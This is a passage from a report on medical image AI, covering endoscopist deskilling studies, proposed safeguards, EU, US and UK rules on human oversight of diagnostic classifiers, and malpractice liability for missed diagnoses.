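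The results of examinations with the AI on give some support to her doubts. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If the endoscopists had become worse only when the AI was off, their rate with it on should have been well above the original 28.4%. It was 25.3%, and the rate for all examinations after the AI's arrival was 24.0%. Rates would fall in both kinds of examination if the later patients had fewer adenomas, or if the endoscopists searched less carefully all the time and the AI made up for only part of the loss.

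Budzyń and colleagues prefer the second explanation. They suggest that randomised trials may even have overestimated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison groups might have been using AI on other days and become worse without it. Zhou replies that one would have to check for each trial whether those doctors had used AI.

Three months is also a very short time to lose a skill built up over decades. The researchers suggest that people who get used to support become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which AI reduced eye movements during colonoscopy, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. A lapse of attention like this could develop within weeks and might disappear as quickly. It would still matter for overruling, but it would need a different remedy from a lost skill.

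The journal printed three letters about the study in December 2025, with a reply. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, accept the finding but object to treating it as a reason to retreat from AI. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and focus more on other parts. An endoscopist might spend less effort watching for polyps and more on exposing every fold of the bowel. They compare this "skill reallocation" to the effect of calculators and autopilots, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills people need when the automation fails.

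This is a reasonable defence of AI as a labour-saving tool, but it is weaker where the clinician is supposed to oversee the AI, because catching a polyp the AI has missed takes the skill the endoscopist has stopped practising.

In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

### Norway and Japan

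In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This measure needs no laboratory result, but it depends on judging size by eye.

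| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group became significantly worse. After the AI was removed, the experienced endoscopists' odds of finding such a polyp were 0.93 times their original odds (range 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 times in Poland.

The experienced group is a weak test of deskilling, though, because the AI had never helped them, and people who have not come to rely on a tool lose little when it is removed. Some endoscopists found the AI's sound signal disturbing, and Pedersen and colleagues think the experienced ones may have been reluctant to use it.

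The part of its gain that the inexperienced group seems to have kept comes mostly from who did the examinations in the last phase. Three of its seven members, who had found fewer polyps than most of their colleagues from the start, did only 14 to 25 examinations each in that phase. The other four had a detection rate of 37.5% before AI and 38.8% after it. The study's adjusted analysis also showed almost no difference between the first and last phases.

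Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when they did their unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the harm may be temporary. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to oversight, because clinicians have to overrule an AI while they are using it.

A Japanese study does not fit this explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Kudo, Ide and colleagues studied a Yokohama hospital from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Its endoscopists also alternated between working with and without AI, but their unaided detection did not decline. It improved among those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced, and did not change among the others.

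As Pedersen and colleagues point out, three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. Ordinary learning could hide some deskilling. The patients in rooms with AI may also have differed from those in rooms without it. Critics noticed that endoscopists had found more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team attributes this mainly to unmeasured differences between patients. The team says that the endoscopists may have carried over skills learned from the AI, but concedes that the study cannot easily separate this from the AI's direct effect. It also considers the existing studies of deskilling too different from one another to support a definite conclusion.

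### Trainees who learn with AI

A trainee who has always had AI may never acquire the skill that an experienced clinician can lose. A study that compares the same doctors before and after AI can't detect this, because such a trainee has no earlier performance without AI to compare. Researchers have to test people who trained with AI and people who trained without it, both with the AI off, and compare the results.

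*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) studied six endoscopists in Poland. Three had used AI during their training, which involved at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, and three had trained conventionally. The researchers looked at the first 1,000 examinations each endoscopist did without AI after qualifying.

The AI-trained endoscopists found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions (12.5% against 7.1%), which are flat growths that are easy to overlook. If AI had kept them from learning to search, one would expect them to have found fewer. They typically spent nine minutes inspecting the bowel, compared with eight for the others, although this figure was missing for 38% of examinations. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists learned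 to look more thoroughly because the AI alerted them so often. The Polish deskilling study used the same Olympus system.

The result covers 6,000 examinations but compares only three endoscopists with three others. Their training was not randomly assigned, and one naturally careful endoscopist could account for much of the difference. The Norwegian endoscopists, who had far less practice with AI (about 100 examinations each), showed no such lasting gain.

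Most other studies of trainees measure how well they do with the AI on. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) pools randomised trials of this kind. In *Impact of an artificial intelligence‐aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality*, a trial with six trainees, AI reduced the share of adenomas they missed from 38.6% to 25.6% but did not significantly change the share of patients in whom they found at least one. Radiology residents in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* also had higher sensitivity with AI on. These results don't show what the trainees learned. A trainee who finds a polyp because the AI drew a box around it may remember what the polyp looked like, or may learn to wait for the AI to mark polyps.

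The gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov fear the second outcome. In their letter about the Polish study, they argue that reduced eye movements could keep trainees from developing the search patterns of good endoscopists. They also worry about serrated polyps, which include the flat lesions just mentioned, because AI does little to help detect them. The Krakow trainees' results for these lesions are mildly reassuring, but six people are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

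### Does the same happen in radiology?

Radiology has much less direct evidence on deskilling. *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice* (2025), a study of a Swedish hospital, still treats the extent of deskilling as a question for further research.

The colonoscopy results may not apply to radiology. An endoscopist has to steer the camera and expose the bowel wall before a polyp is visible to the endoscopist or the AI, so a lower detection rate may reflect hurried handling as much as poorer recognition. A radiologist, by contrast, is given the complete image. Radiologists also learn less from their mistakes, because a cancer they dismiss on a mammogram may not be discovered for years, whereas a laboratory examines the polyps an endoscopist removes.

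In the hypothetical group of 10,000 women, the AI misses six of 60 cancers. At the Nottingham readers' detection rate of 71% without AI, a radiologist would find about four of those six. If her unaided detection fell by a fifth, the relative size of the Polish decline, she would find between three and four, a difference no department would notice in its statistics. If the AI then became unavailable, the same decline would affect detection of all 60 cancers, and double reading that used to find 44 would find about 35. Nobody has shown that radiologists lose this much skill, but a department that monitors results only with the AI on would not discover such a loss until it had to work without the AI.

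### Safeguards

The most common proposal is for clinicians to work regular sessions with the AI switched off. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend such sessions for trainees, along with formal competence tests and teaching on the lesions that AI handles poorly. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend them for everyone, either in routine work or in simulation, and want hospitals to separately audit performance with and without AI. Neither letter cites a trial of AI-off sessions.

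The Polish study bears on this proposal, although it wasn't designed to test it. After AI was introduced, its endoscopists still did 47% of their examinations without it, far more unaided practice than most hospitals could offer, yet their detection rate fell. If the fall was real, unaided practice alone did not prevent it. The Yokohama endoscopists had a similar mix of aided and unaided examinations and showed no decline. Neither study had a group that always used AI, so the Polish decline might have been worse without the unaided practice.

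AI-off sessions also put patients at risk if the AI finds cancers that clinicians would miss. Using simulations or old images with known diagnoses would avoid that risk and let a department measure unaided skill directly. A radiologist's test score would be a poor guide to her performance in screening, but the department could compare it with her earlier scores on tests of similar difficulty.

Reading each image before seeing the AI's answer is a less demanding form of practice, and Pesapane puts it first on his list of what radiology residents should learn. It has radiologists make an unaided judgement on every image, which they can't do if they see the AI's marks from the start. Experiments have tested this order as a way to catch wrong advice, with modest results, but they don't show whether it preserves skill over the years. The mammography experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite gives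 a reason to doubt that it does, since radiologists may search less carefully when they know that the AI will check their work.

Budzyń and his co-authors also suggest cognitive forcing, but the experiment with photographs of meals did not test how well people performed without AI afterwards.

Pesapane also wants residents to write a line whenever they overrule the AI or accept its answer over their own, and to practise explaining these disagreements in meetings. After a year, the notes would show where the AI tends to fail in that department. They could also supply teaching cases, provided that a biopsy or follow-up has established whether the resident or the AI was right. Without a confirmed answer, a resident who studies disagreements may learn only to predict the AI's output. These proposals come from Pesapane's own teaching, and he gives no test results for them.

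European endoscopists now have a curriculum for using AI safely, but Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that there is little evidence on which to base training guidelines. Budzyń and colleagues propose a randomised crossover trial that would provide some. Some endoscopists would start with AI and others without, and the groups would later swap. An event such as the suspension of a screening programme would affect both groups at once, so researchers could separate its effect from that of the AI.

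## What does the law require of human oversight?

EU law will require developers to design medical AI so that people can overrule it, and hospitals to appoint competent people to do so. US federal law mainly regulates the software and leaves its use to clinicians and hospitals. The UK has no general AI statute and relies on rules for medical devices, radiation and screening. All three require evidence that the software works, but very little evidence that clinicians catch its errors.

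### How an image classifier becomes high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI adopted in 2024, sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. An image classifier usually becomes high-risk under Article 6(1), which sets two conditions. The classifier must be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, which include the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale. For medical devices, this is a notified body, which national authorities designate to certify products.

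Most image classifiers meet both conditions. AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi* explains that the MDR currently puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in risk class IIa or higher, and these classes require a notified body.

The European Parliament and Council's amendment, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health. This makes little difference to a classifier sold as a device in its own right, because the classifier is the product, not a component. The maker of a triage tool built into a scanner might claim that the tool only saves time, but if a failure could delay an urgent diagnosis, the tool would probably still count as a safety component.

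### What Article 14 requires of developers

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Because this is a design requirement, it applies to the company that develops the classifier (the provider). The provider can build safeguards into the product, such as an alert that appears only after the radiologist's own reading, or specify measures for the hospital to carry out. In either case, the people assigned to oversight must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

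The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. A radiologist would need to know how often the AI's flags are right at her department's threshold and which cancers it tends to miss. Somebody also has to monitor the flag rates, since she can't detect drift by reading one mammogram at a time.

Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This requirement is weak, because being aware of a bias does not remove it. In the experiment by Sakamoto and colleagues, physicians who had to judge whether an AI's list contained the right diagnosis were no more accurate than those who did not.

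The third ability is to interpret the output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". This does not require a provider to supply a heatmap. A clear score with good instructions might be enough, which seems sensible because heatmaps have performed poorly in tests.

Fourth, the overseer must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Ordinary reading with AI marks easily meets this requirement. The "either-positive" rule, under which an AI flag alone leads to a recall, is harder to defend because no one can reject the flag before the woman is recalled.

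The last ability is to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. A screening department can switch off its classifier at any time, but this helps only if it still has enough radiologists to read the images without AI and they have kept the skill to do so.

It is unclear whether Article 14 requires a person to look at every image. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There is no such rule for medical images. A hospital that let AI clear mammograms without a human reader could argue that audits and a cautious threshold are proportionate to the risk. A critic could reply that a person cannot reverse an all-clear without seeing the image.

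Technical standards should eventually make the article more specific, but they are late. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA) has published its own *Human oversight guideline*, based on the 2024 version of the Act.

### What Article 26 requires of hospitals

A hospital that uses a classifier is a "deployer" under the Act. *Article 26* (also in the European Commission's edition) requires it to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

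In a radiology department, competence should mean being able to read the image without the AI, since the experiments found that clinicians without this skill are the easiest to mislead. Authority should include the power to send a case to a colleague even if the AI has given it a low score. Support presumably includes enough time to disagree with the AI.

But the article doesn't define any of the terms, and it leaves hospitals free to organise their own staff and resources. It sets no minimum reading time and no limit on images per session, and it doesn't require hospitals to check whether their overseers notice errors.

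Hospitals must monitor the AI system. If a hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Six months is far too short for breast screening, where it can take two or three years to find out whether a flag the radiologist rejected was a cancer. The duty covers only the automatic logs, which may not include the radiologist's first opinion and final decision unless the provider designed the system to record them.

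The Act also includes a general duty to train staff. This has applied since February 2025, but the amendment weakened it. Hospitals must now "take measures to support" their staff's knowledge of AI, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. The European Parliament and Council justify the change by citing the burden on smaller organisations. The stricter wording of Article 26 will still apply to high-risk systems once it takes effect.

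### Does a patient have a right to an explanation?

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful. The organisation must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right seems to cover a woman whose radiologist missed her cancer after the AI classified her mammogram as normal.

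However, the right covers only systems listed in Annex III, which sets out sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Medical image classifiers are normally high-risk under Annex I instead, so Article 86 does not cover them. The same limit applies to the duty in Article 26 to tell people that an AI is helping to make decisions about them. Emergency care may be an exception, because Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients. A classifier that sets the order in which doctors see patients in an emergency department might count as a triage system, but one that only reorders a radiologist's worklist probably would not.

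Data protection law may also give patients a right to an explanation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic of decisions made solely by automated means. A radiologist's diagnosis would not normally be such a decision. But in a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can be an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. If courts applied this reasoning to medicine, a patient's claim to an explanation would be stronger the more closely the radiologist had followed the AI.

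### The 2026 amendment

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). For AI that is high-risk through product law, including medical devices, the requirements in Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules.

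Many classifiers will remain outside the rules even after that date. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a classifier in 2029 to which neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but whether a public hospital counts as a public authority may depend on national law.

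The larger dispute was whether the Act should apply directly to medical devices. Its requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, which include the MDR. For products under the laws in Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the EU has to write equivalent requirements into each product law. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B, as part of a wider proposal to simplify device law, summarised by the European Parliament (2025). Medical Device Network reports that the Parliament supported the move by a large majority on 26 March 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep the AI Act's requirements alongside those of the MDR. MedTech Europe, the industry's association, says that the Council's position prevailed. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the two institutions agreed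 on 7 May that devices would stay in Section A and only machinery would move to Section B.

Manufacturers had argued that they would have to meet two overlapping sets of rules. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) describes the outcome for devices as unfortunate. The amendment's preamble, however, states that the AI Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency, and so complements product law without duplicating it.

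The move might not have changed much for developers. According to Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, the AI Act's requirements would instead have been transferred into the MDR's safety requirements. It might have affected hospitals more. For machinery, the amendment requires the Commission to carry over the design requirements and a few of the manufacturer's duties, but not Article 26. If the EU had treated medical devices the same way, the Article 26 duty to assign competent overseers could have disappeared.

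The EU could still weaken Article 14 for medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit some of the Act's requirements because product law already gives equal protection. It may limit Article 14 but not Article 26. The MDR requires manufacturers to reduce errors in use, but it has no counterpart to Article 14's list of what overseers must be able to do, so the Commission probably could not remove much of that list.

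Negotiations on the MDR itself are continuing, and the law firm Taylor Wessing expects them to become the main forum for this question (*AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026). *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* (Calea Europeană) reports that the Parliament's health committee wants to remove duplicate requirements for AI devices, but also wants hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk ones.

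The Commission's proposal would also change the risk classes. According to AboutPharma, some software for non-serious conditions would drop to class I, where manufacturers certify their own products. Because this software would no longer need a notified body, it would also stop being high-risk under the AI Act, and Articles 14 and 26 would not apply to it. Software for serious conditions such as cancer would stay in the higher classes. A draft Parliament report would revise the proposed classes further but is not expected to let much more software into class I, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

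### The US exemption for decision support

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some clinical decision support from regulation as a medical device. The FDA divides the exemption into four criteria, and software has to meet all of them:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from another measuring system.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
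3. It is intended to support or give recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Image classifiers fail the first criterion, so they remain regulated devices however good their explanations are. A program may be exempt if a radiologist types "mass with a spiky edge" into it and it recommends a biopsy, citing the relevant guideline. If the program finds the spiky edge in the mammogram itself, it is a device, even if its recommendation and citation are the same. A product that worked from radiologists' written descriptions, as GPT-5 did in the experiment by Song and colleagues, could also pass the first criterion, and its status would then depend on the other three.

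This distinction is crude because it depends on the type of input, not on the risk or on whether a clinician can check the reasoning. The evidence on explanations gives it some support, though. A doctor can look up a guideline and see whether it fits the patient, but no existing explanation reliably lets her find out why a classifier gave an image a high score.

### What the FDA expects of a clinician's review

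The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four criteria. The FDA issued it on 6 January 2026 to replace the 2022 version, and reissued it on 29 January. As guidance, it does not bind companies or courts. It can't exempt an image classifier, but it shows when the agency is willing to treat a clinician's review as a safeguard.

The FDA expects the software or its labelling to give clinicians the information they need to review the basis of a recommendation. According to the CITI Program, which runs courses on research regulation, the main items include the intended users and patients, the data the software needs, a plain-language summary of how the developers built and validated it, and its known limitations. The output should also show which facts about the patient the software used, and whether any were missing or unusual. This would help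 a clinician judge whether the software suits her patient. The guidance doesn't ask developers to show that clinicians who receive this information reject wrong advice more often.

The FDA also takes automation bias into account. According to *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, the agency warns that clinicians may rely too much on software, especially when time is short, and it continues to regulate software meant for time-critical decisions. The reasoning is that a clinician without time to check the basis of a recommendation cannot act as a safeguard, so the FDA has to check the software itself. The agency will also consider the software's level of automation, according to the National Law Review.

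The 2022 version treated urgency as part of the third criterion. The new one moves it to the fourth, where it fits better because that criterion is about independent review. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA's overall approach has not changed, and criticises the agency for still not explaining which decisions count as time-critical. An emergency physician's decision about a suspected stroke surely does. It is less clear whether a radiologist's does when she spends 30 seconds on each mammogram in a long session, since she has no emergency to deal with but little time to check anything.

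### What the FDA requires for image classifiers

Image classifiers are medical devices, so their manufacturers generally need the FDA's permission to sell them, and some have to test them with clinicians. Under the FDA's regulation for software that detects and helps diagnose suspected cancers on medical images (21 CFR 892.2090), the manufacturer has to show that the intended users perform better with the software than without it. This requirement is closer to testing human oversight than anything in Articles 14 or 26 of the EU AI Act.

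But the test measures average performance, so a product could pass it and still lead radiologists to overlook the cancers that the AI misses, as happened in Nottingham. For software that only moves urgent scans up the queue, the manufacturer instead has to show that the software triages effectively, for example by getting urgent scans read sooner. But radiologists who see that a scan has been flagged may also diagnose it differently.

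The FDA regulates products, not the practice of medicine, so a hospital has no general federal duty like the one in Article 26. Mammography is a partial exception, because the Mammography Quality Standards Act requires a qualified physician to interpret the images and sign the report. This rules out leaving mammograms to an AI alone. To stay qualified, physicians must also have read at least 960 examinations in the previous two years. Readings done with AI count towards this number, so the requirement doesn't guarantee that physicians keep their skill at reading without it.

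The same rules require every facility to follow up its positive mammograms, compare them with biopsy results, and analyse the outcomes each year for each physician. If the facility learns that a woman it examined later developed cancer, it must review her earlier mammograms. Facilities could use these audits to measure how well radiologists overrule the AI if they also recorded what the AI had shown the radiologists, but the rules don't require them to.

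### Discrimination rules and state laws

A federal rule from 2024, 45 CFR 92.210, prohibits healthcare providers that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, including image classifiers. From 1 May 2025, providers also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the wider rule's extension to gender identity, but not the duties on decision tools themselves.

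The duty to look for such inputs fits image classifiers poorly. The age-biased model in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment picked up patients' age from the X-ray itself. A hospital that only asked the vendor for a list of inputs might be told "chest X-ray" and find no problem. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the hospital would need to compare the model's errors across groups of patients to discover a violation. The rule also doesn't specifically require a clinician to review the output.

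Some states require clinicians to review AI output. Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI to help with diagnosis only if they review all records created with it, following standards set by the state's medical board. They must also tell patients that they use AI. The law doesn't specify how a clinician should review a record or require evidence that the review corrects anything, so a radiologist who glances at an AI's all-clear and signs it off might well comply.

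Other state laws on human review concern insurers. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed professional to make the decision when an insurer's AI suggests that a treatment is not medically necessary. It does not govern how a radiologist uses a classifier.

### The United Kingdom

UK law has no equivalent of Article 14. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates image classifiers as medical devices, mostly under regulations from 2002 that derive from older EU law. Great Britain also accepts devices certified under EU rules, so British hospitals can buy many of the same products as EU hospitals.

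Other rules make it difficult to remove the human reader. Medical radiation regulations from 2017 require hospitals in Great Britain to ensure that a trained and authorised person records a clinical evaluation of each X-ray exposure. The NHS Breast Screening Programme goes further by requiring two human readers. In England, NHS safety standards also require organisations that introduce health software to keep a record of its hazards and to have a registered clinician as clinical safety officer. Automation bias is an obvious hazard to include, but the standards don't prescribe a test for it.

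These rules may change. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission to advise on new regulation of AI in healthcare. The agency also runs AI Airlock, a programme in which developers and regulators work through problems with real products. Arnold & Porter report that the programme's results published in summer 2026 concern the difficulty of deciding what counts as a device, defining its intended purpose, and managing changes over its lifetime. Such changes matter for oversight because radiologists who have learned an older version's weaknesses may not know those of the new one.

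### What the rules assume and what they test

| Rules | What they assume about clinicians | What someone has to test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | With suitable design and training, they can recognise errors and override the AI | The provider tests the system and the hospital monitors it |
| US exemption for decision support | They can check the basis of advice if they have the information and the time | No FDA review before sale |
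| US device rules for cancer-detection software | They perform better with the software | The manufacturer compares users' performance with and without it |
| Texas Senate Bill 1188 | Their review makes AI-assisted diagnosis safe | Nothing specific |
| UK rules | Trained readers remain responsible for evaluating images | The manufacturer tests the device, and in England the hospital assesses hazards |

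The European rules are worded generally for good reason. The AI Act covers everything from recruitment software to surgical robots, so it could hardly prescribe a reader study with a fixed number of wrong marks. Requiring that clinicians be able to override the classifier also makes sense, even if they do so imperfectly, because otherwise nobody could correct even an obvious mistake. Clinicians often have information that the classifier lacks, such as the patient's history, which improved radiologists' accuracy in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. The large screening studies in Germany and Sweden also had good results with radiologists making the final decision.

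The American exemption has a different justification. If the FDA reviewed every program that matches a patient's records to a guideline, useful software would cost more and reach doctors later. Leaving the simpler programs to the clinician's judgement also lets the agency concentrate on those that are harder to check.

Critics object that the rules treat oversight as a safeguard before anyone has shown that it works. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight", a proposal by Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy. An institution would first have to justify using an AI system and evaluate it, and the public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan. Green developed the idea for government algorithms, but applied to medicine, it would require a hospital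 or screening programme to produce evidence that its radiologists can catch the classifier's errors before relying on them to do so.

The EU could partly achieve this without a new law. Article 9 of the AI Act already requires providers to test high-risk systems to find the most suitable ways of managing their risks. If clinicians' review is one of those ways, it is reasonable to expect a provider to test that too, using images the classifier got wrong. The Commission also has to publish guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26 and, by 2 September 2027, a voluntary template for monitoring products after sale. It could use both to ask for the rates at which clinicians wrongly accept and wrongly reject the AI's output. Otherwise, a provider could meet Article 14 with a warning in the manual about automation bias and a button for dismissing flags. Liability law would determine whether a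 patient harmed by a missed cancer could win compensation from the provider or the hospital.

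## Who is legally liable when the clinician or the AI is wrong?

A patient harmed by a wrong reading can sue the clinician, the hospital or the classifier's manufacturer. A claim against the clinician is usually for negligence. In the United States and Germany, the patient must show that the clinician owed her a duty of care, breached it, and caused her injury by doing so. The clinician breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent clinician in the same specialty would have done with the resources available.

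Missing a cancer is not negligent in itself, because competent radiologists miss some. The patient usually needs an expert to testify that a careful radiologist would have seen it. Hindustan Times' *Grieving Portland family awarded $7.8 million after doctor missed a cancerous mass* describes a malpractice case and does not mention AI. After an eleven-day trial, an Oregon jury found a radiologist negligent for overlooking a mass on a woman's scans two years in a row. The family's lawyer called the verdict "rare".

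### The framework of Price, Gerke and Cohen

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen, examines how AI advice affects a physician's liability. In their example, an AI recommends either the standard dose of a cancer drug or an unusual one. The advice can be right or wrong, and the physician can follow or reject it, which gives eight combinations. In four of them, the patient is unharmed and has no claim. The table shows the other four.

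| AI's advice | What the physician does | Liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, wrong for this patient | Follows it | Probably not |
| Standard dose, right for this patient | Gives an unusual dose | Probably |
| Unusual dose, right for this patient | Gives the standard dose | Probably not |
| Unusual dose, wrong for this patient | Follows it | Probably |

Physicians who give standard care are safe from liability even if the AI correctly advised something else, but they risk liability if they depart from standard care, even on the AI's recommendation. The law therefore encourages physicians to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. This could change if following AI advice becomes part of the standard of care.

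This framework applies less clearly to reading an image than to choosing a dose, because a guideline can specify a dose but not the correct reading of a particular scan. The standard of care concerns how carefully and competently the radiologist reads, so she can't protect herself by choosing the "standard" answer. She has to show that a competent colleague could have read the scan the same way.

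### One missed brain bleed

Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. A radiologist reads the CT scan and reports no bleeding, so the doctors give a drug that dissolves clots. But there was a small bleed, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage. The radiologist's legal position depends partly on what the AI had shown her.

A radiologist may notice a bleed but drop the finding because the AI called the scan normal. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*, a Japanese paper from 2026, discusses this situation. Japan's health ministry has treated AI as a tool since 2018 and leaves final responsibility for the diagnosis with the physician. An American court would probably also hold that the AI's result does not excuse the radiologist if a competent one would have reported the bleed. If she had recorded her own reading before seeing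 the AI's, that record would help the patient prove that the bleed was visible.

The patient could also sue the manufacturer, but one miss does not prove the product is defective. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% misses one bleed in ten even when it works as described. The patient would have a better claim if the classifier performed worse than the manufacturer stated, or if the manufacturer knew the classifier often missed small bleeds and did not warn hospitals.

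In another version, the AI flags the bleed and the radiologist dismisses the flag as a false alarm. This is not necessarily negligent, since many flags are false. But she can no longer argue that nothing drew her attention to the spot, and the patient's expert witness will ask why she did not look again or consult a colleague. The patient has little basis for a claim against the manufacturer, because the classifier was right.

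If both the radiologist and the AI missed the bleed, the radiologist can argue that it must have been hard to see. This argument is fairly weak, because classifiers sometimes miss things that radiologists find easily. A claim against the manufacturer also becomes harder to prove, because the patient has to show that a correct flag would probably have changed the report. The manufacturer could point out that radiologists in the German screening study rejected slightly more than half of the AI's alerts. The patient could reply that radiologists presumably accept a larger share of correct alerts.

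Finally, the radiologist may not have used an AI that her hospital had. If competent radiologists still commonly read such scans without AI, she has probably met the standard of care. Many American courts also protect doctors who follow a "respectable minority" of their profession, even when its methods are somewhat dated. This defence will weaken as AI becomes routine for a given type of scan, and it would already be weaker in a hospital whose own protocol requires the AI. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) suggest that failing to adopt new tools could eventually count as harmful.

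Courts occasionally demand more than a profession's usual practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington state found eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a simple glaucoma test, even though doctors did not routinely test patients that young. The decision remains unusual, but a patient could cite it to argue that a radiologist should have used an available AI. However, the glaucoma test was cheap and harmless, while a classifier produces false alarms.

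### Claims against the hospital

A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees. But many American hospital doctors are independent contractors. To hold the hospital liable for a contractor's negligence, a patient has to show that the hospital presented the doctor as its own and that the patient relied on this.

The hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by buying a classifier without checking whether it suits its patients, or by failing to install an update. Mello and Guha mention a case in which patients accused an Atlanta hospital of failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. Courts have not settled how thoroughly a hospital must check the products it buys. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a New Mexico appeals court refused to make a hospital strictly liable for a defective jaw implant that a doctor had chosen. The court left open whether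 the hospital had a duty to investigate the implant's safety, and observed that such a duty might add cost without much benefit if the hospital repeated the FDA's work. That reasoning is less persuasive for classifiers, because a hospital can learn things from its own scanners and patients that the FDA could not have known.

A hospital could also be at fault for how it organises the work. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that reduces its physicians to checking an AI's output and gives them more patients because checking is quicker. Most of the physicians would probably accept whatever the AI suggests. If a patient then sued over an error, a court that examined only the physician's decision would overlook the clinic's part in it. The work schedule might be the most useful evidence against the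 hospital in the case of the patient with the brain bleed.

### What courts have decided since 2019

A search in October 2026 found no court decision on who is liable for an image classifier's diagnostic error. Some disputes may have ended in private settlements, which leave no public judgment.

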